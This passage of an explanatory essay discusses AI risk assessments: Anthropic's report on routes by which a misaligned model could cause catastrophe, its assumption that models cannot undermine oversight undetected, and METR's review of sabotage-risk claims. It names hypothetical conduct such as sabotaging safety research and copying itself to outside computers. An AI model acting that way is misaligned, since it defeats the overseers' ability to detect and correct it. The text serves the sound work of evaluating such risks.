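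The August report breaks the judgement into parts. It lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. It then considers different kinds of misalignment and, for each, roughly multiplies its likelihood by the harm it could do and the chance that the safeguards fail.

Many of these estimates depend on the same claim, that the models probably cannot undermine Anthropic's oversight without leaving evidence. If the claim is true, finding no evidence of a type of misalignment is a good reason to think that type is rare. If it is false, several reassuring findings fail together, as the ten papers do. Suppose, with invented figures, that three factors are each 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false, and that it has a 5 per cent chance of being false. Multiplying the three average values gives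 a risk of 0.17 per cent, but the correct figure is 0.72 per cent. Anthropic itself treats the claim as central, so critics at least know to examine it.

Outside reviewers can challenge such points. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed two of the February arguments. METR (2026) agreed with the overall rating of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 but found that several subclaims needed more analysis and experiments to support them. METR (2026) also concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating of the risk that its models could automate research and development.

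METR also wrote that it would have been less confident in its judgement about sabotage if the public hadn't already been using Claude Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This track record is reasonable evidence about a model whose failures people can survive, but Bowkis and colleagues say developers can't rely on this kind of feedback for a much more dangerous system, because they would need the assessment before deploying it.

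*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases because they often justify a finished system at the point of deployment, whereas engineers in industries such as aviation use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Starting earlier would be especially useful when all the planned tests rely on the same assumption, because a developer who learned this during training could still design some that don't.
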